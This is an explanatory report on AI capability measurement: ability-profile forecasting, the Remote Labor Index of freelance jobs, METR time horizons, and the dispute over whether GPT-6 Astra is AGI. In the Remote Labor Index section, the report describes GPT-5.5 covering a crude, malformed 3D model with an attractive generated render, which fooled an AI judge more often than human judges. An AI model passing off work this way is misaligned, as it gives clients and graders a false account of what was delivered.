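The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they measured how a model's success rate fell as the demand rose, using only questions whose demands on the other scales were no higher. A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model at level 4 for logic and level 2 for medical knowledge will probably fail a question that needs logic at level 1 and medical knowledge at level 4, because the question demands more medical knowledge than the model has.

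To turn the ratings into forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model on that model's past successes and failures. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that the program gives higher odds of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does giving every question the model's average success rate.

| Questions to forecast | AUROC | Typical error in the stated odds |
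|---|---|---|
| From tasks the program had trained on | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model trained to make the same forecasts from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the version published in Nature, reports forecasting accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 study, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

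The ratings also showed that some benchmarks have misleading labels. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was also considerably demanding on most of the other scales.

This is good evidence that ability scores carry over from one set of questions to another, but much weaker evidence that they predict success at jobs. The questions were in text, and few required a model to act and then respond to what happened. Forecasts for models that reason at length lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks, partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough to make those models fail. A model's ability level also marks the difficulty at which it fails half the time, a failure rate few clients would accept.

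### Buying finished work from freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance jobs. The group bought finished work from freelancers, mostly on the hiring website Upwork. The set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each consists of the brief, the files a worker needs, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The group keeps 230 of the projects private.

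An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then spend up to 20 minutes each comparing it with the professional's version, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving judges a detailed checklist for each project, but dropped it because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. A list of requirements for human-level AI can have the same weakness.

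The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because they would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and it will be a better test of the method now that more projects pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Most were cheap, and together the six made up 1.2% of the total price. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added newer models in mid-2026, and Anthropic reported the November results when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

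| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. For one commission, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and render a picture from it. It built a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D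 file and looking at the model, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

### Why good parts made bad jobs

GPT-5 had an AGI Score of 57% but an automation rate of 1.7%, partly because errors add up over a long task. If one bad part is enough for a client to reject a ten-part project, a system that gets each part right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of projects, and one that gets each part right 91.5% of the time will complete about 41%. As a system improved by about 20 points on every part, its automation rate would barely rise at first and then seem to jump.

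Real projects are more complicated, because some parts are harder than others and failures tend to occur together. Many agents in 2025 also did not check their work, and missed errors that anyone who opened the files would have noticed. Judges found corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% of deliveries and incomplete work in 35.7%, including an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. In one set of pictures of a house, the building changed from view to view.

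The component tests also left out much of what the projects required. Most well-known benchmarks consist of text questions, whereas the index includes a lot of drawing, sound, video and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to weaknesses listed in the AGI Score, especially in seeing and hearing. They found that models succeeded in areas where they were already strong, such as writing reports and coding interactive charts. GPT-5 scored only four out of ten for visual processing, so its scores on separate abilities were a better guide to its work than its total score.

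Some of the rise since then came from the harness. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The published rates do not separate the effect of this harness from the effect of the new models. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

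The rise shows that the low scores of 2025 were a poor guide to how long AI would be unable to do whole jobs. Models with similar results on a component test can also perform very differently at work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, each with its better harness, but Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects.

An automation rate of 41.3% means that the AI's work was acceptable on 99 of 240 projects. It does not mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, or even 41% of remote work, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. An employee with the same success rate would also be unlikely to keep a job.

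The comparison is also demanding because it measures the machine against a different specialist on each project. An animator might match the professional on most animation projects but no architecture projects, so very few people would reach 41% across all 23 categories.

With 99 successes, researchers could also test directly whether component scores predict success at whole jobs. They could rate every project on scales like those of Zhou and colleagues and check whether a model's profile predicts which projects it completes. The six successes of October 2025 were too few for that.

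### One scale of human working time

The best-known alternative to a list of requirements is the time horizon, a single scale that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. The original tasks mostly took METR's contractors eight hours or less, and models could soon do most of them. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January but wrote that even the new set had relatively few that the latest models could not do. METR needs tasks that a model fails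 to estimate where its success drops to 50%, and models have improved a good deal since January.

The Center for AI Safety checked whether METR's scale, which rates tasks by how long they take people, would also work for freelance projects, since it knew how long each had taken a professional. Models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything slightly more so. They could finish hours' worth of human coding or digital art in minutes, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Longer work does tend to be harder for AI in software engineering and research, where METR's tasks come from, but across a mixture of trades, the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard the work is for AI.

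## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that human-level AI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia had said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a long-standing research conference on the subject, responded by comparing the system with the tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's.

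### Two announcements without a test

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Axios quoted his closing words in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 Is Already So Strong, So Why Won't We Call It AGI?"). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

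On 6 September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. His commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

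Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed, so nobody could say what result would have proved them wrong. Gary Marcus called Huang's post "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read Brockman more kindly, as making a historical claim about the start of an era. The first smartphone, for example, began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. Read this way, Brockman's claim may turn out to be right, but it cannot be checked now. It is also weaker than his remark in another interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

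### What Astra scored

The benchmarks below are the main ones OpenAI reported, apart from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness.

| Benchmark | What the system does | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Builds working attacks on software flaws | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a computer | 72.6% |
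| Agents' Last Exam | Carries out realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers very difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automates a workflow of many steps | 41.4% |

Astra was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 minutes for Astra, according to Business Standard. It is much harder to say whether Astra's scores amount to human level. On Humanity's Last Exam, specialists do far better than Astra in their own fields, but hardly any would reach its 57% across all fields. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench can't be judged good or bad until someone tests office workers on the same workflows.

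OpenAI also warned that it had run these tests in research settings or through its API, and that Astra might behave differently in ChatGPT, where it has other instructions and tools. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* ("Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?") highlighted this warning, which matters to anyone using the table to predict everyday performance.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The Society began by stating that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI. It then collected the proposals that researchers had made, many of which need very different equipment:

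- Turing's imitation game, and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot account for from its design;
- psychometric tests, the kind psychologists give people;
- Nilsson's employment test, and METR's measure of how long a task an AI can finish alone;
- the coffee test, a test for a robot student, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a system has to solve problems using whatever the room contains;
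- the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates new interactive environments and adapts them to the system's level and speed;
- benchmarks for Atari games, robot control, driving and automated scientific discovery;
- Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, and a ten-task test by Marcus and Miles Brundage.

The Society's table describes each test and gives Astra's result. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the entry is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the results came from earlier OpenAI models. Diario TI reports that the Society distinguished in its review between direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it had found no comparable test.

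Results from earlier models deserve more weight on some tests than on others. GPT-5 did well in Jones and Bergen's Turing trials, and a later model could probably do as well. But success there depended heavily on the persona in a model's instructions, so a newer model could do worse if its developers had trained it to sound less like a person. The Lovelace Test's criterion is a problem because the designers of a trained neural network can rarely trace a particular output back to its design, so a very ordinary poem might pass.

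Tests that need a body pose a further problem. Astra cannot take the coffee test until someone chooses a robot for it, and the result would depend partly on the robot. The Society therefore treated such gaps as missing evidence, not as failures, and concluded that the published evidence did not yet establish that Astra was AGI. It would have reached this careful conclusion about almost any new model a week after release, because companies run few of the tests on its list before a launch.

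### A proof by a different model

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can break down, for example if the speed becomes infinite at some point. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

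An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra then formalised and verified it, putting the argument into a form that a computer can check step by step. The AGI Society used the case to make the general point that an ability shown somewhere among several AI systems does not necessarily belong to any particular one of them.

Suppose one system can prove theorems but cannot use a spreadsheet, and another can use a spreadsheet but cannot prove theorems. A list of what "AI can do" would include both abilities, but neither system could derive a formula and then put it into a spreadsheet for an engineer. The OECD's ratings combined the abilities of different systems in this way. Astra deserves credit for formalising the proof, but not for devising it.

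The distinction matters less for what OpenAI could build than for what Astra is. A company that has both models might be able to connect them, but then the claim would be about the connected system, which would have to be tested.

### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

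The bet sorts the tasks by the kind of person who could be expected to do them.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write brief biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert |
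| The most proficient people | Write books that could win a Pulitzer; write screenplays that could win an Oscar; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

A panel of judges will decide the bet. Developers may not use ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks, which rules out the simplest switch system, but they may spend around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work tailoring a system to a task. The pair left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on progress in hardware.

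The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system that could do everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would still need to complete two of the last four for Brundage to win the bet. A reader commented under the original post that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks verge on superintelligence. Even the first group includes work that most adults could not do, since a later amendment asks for obituaries of the quality that the New York Times prints.

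In reply to Huang, Marcus said Astra had done one or two of the tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that he had earlier predicted no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025. Brundage's odds concern what AI will do by the end of 2027 and do not imply that Astra has already done eight. The judges have until then to decide, so the only count for Astra so far comes from Marcus, who is a party to the bet.

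The published evidence is strongest for two tasks, learning new video games and formalising proofs. For the first, Astra has played ARC-AGI-3, although those games are small. For the second, it has worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, while the amended bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. For legal work, OpenAI's announcement includes a testimonial, quoted by Live Science, in which Niko Grupen of the legal software company Harvey praises Astra for pointing out unsupported assumptions, but a customer's praise does not measure how often Astra invents a case.

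If Marcus is right about the total, Astra fails at least two of the four tasks in the first group. That would be much stronger evidence against the claim than its failure to write a prize-winning screenplay.

### For and against

The best argument for the claim is that a single model can do many different things, unlike the systems that first matched people on vision and language benchmarks. Astra solves research mathematics problems, operates ordinary software, finds security flaws and learns games without being told the rules. The games are the most important evidence, because the builders of a switch system could not have prepared for them.

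Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* adds that Astra meets the research firm's earlier definition of "competent AGI", a first stage it expected between 2026 and 2030. Such a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over days, and detects gaps in its own knowledge but cannot reliably fill them. Writing the definition first guards against adjusting it to fit the model. But a system that needs close supervision in a single domain is far from matching people across the whole range of cognitive work, so the label "AGI" overstates what the definition requires.

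Forrester's analysts also conceded that Astra retains what it learns for only one session and collaborates unreliably. GPT-5 had shown the same gap in lasting memory on the AGI Score. Astra's notation for the ARC-AGI-3 games has this limit too. Huxiu observes that Astra discards its notes after each task and cannot build on them in the next.

Reliability is another weakness. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long, if the rate has to be 80%.

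Marcus's main objection, made before the launch in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, is that people commit the fallacy of composition when they infer ability at everything from brilliance at some mathematics. He thinks mathematics is a special case because developers can generate as many problems as they like and check the answers automatically, which they cannot do for military strategy. They can do both for games, so Astra's success at games does not refute him.

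The scores fit this explanation only partly. Astra scores near 100% on mathematics and security flaws, where a computer can check the result, and 41.4% on office workflows. But a computer can also check many command-line tasks, and Astra scores 57.9% there. The percentages also depend on how hard each benchmark's designers made it, so comparing them cannot show whether the explanation is right.

OpenAI said Astra had solved open mathematics problems. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus also noted that OpenAI had not listed the problems on which Astra failed, so nobody could work out a success rate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, replicated about half of the results within a day using Claude Fable, which was already public. This weakens the idea that Astra was a leap beyond its rivals, though it makes the state of AI as a whole look stronger. Marcus did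 not dismiss the model. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes his remark after the launch that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance".

### The facts and the choice of test

Much of the disagreement would remain if everyone accepted the same measurements, because the standards differ.

| Standard | What it requires | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's competent AGI | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | Met, in Forrester's judgement |
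| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Nearly full marks with the adapted harness, though ARC Prize does not count this as AGI |
| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown; about 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count |

The definition in OpenAI's own Charter is one of the stricter ones, and Brockman's claim is hard to defend by that standard. The Remote Labor Index covers only part of the economy, but there is no obvious reason to expect Astra to do better at the work the index leaves out, such as managing a team or repairing a roof.

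Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general. Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't, although Huxiu argues that nobody would dispute it if it had. People who require a body and people who require only office work would disagree about a machine that had every mental ability of an adult but no hands.

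Live Science reported that OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The decision concerned the model's behavior and provides little evidence of what Astra can do.

A small study could answer some of the factual questions. Researchers could show Astra and fifty adults the same ten films in the week of their release and ask both about the characters' motives and the plot twists. Graders would then mark the answers without knowing who gave them. The result would show whether Marcus's count is too low on a task that most adults can do, though it would not settle whether Astra is AGI.
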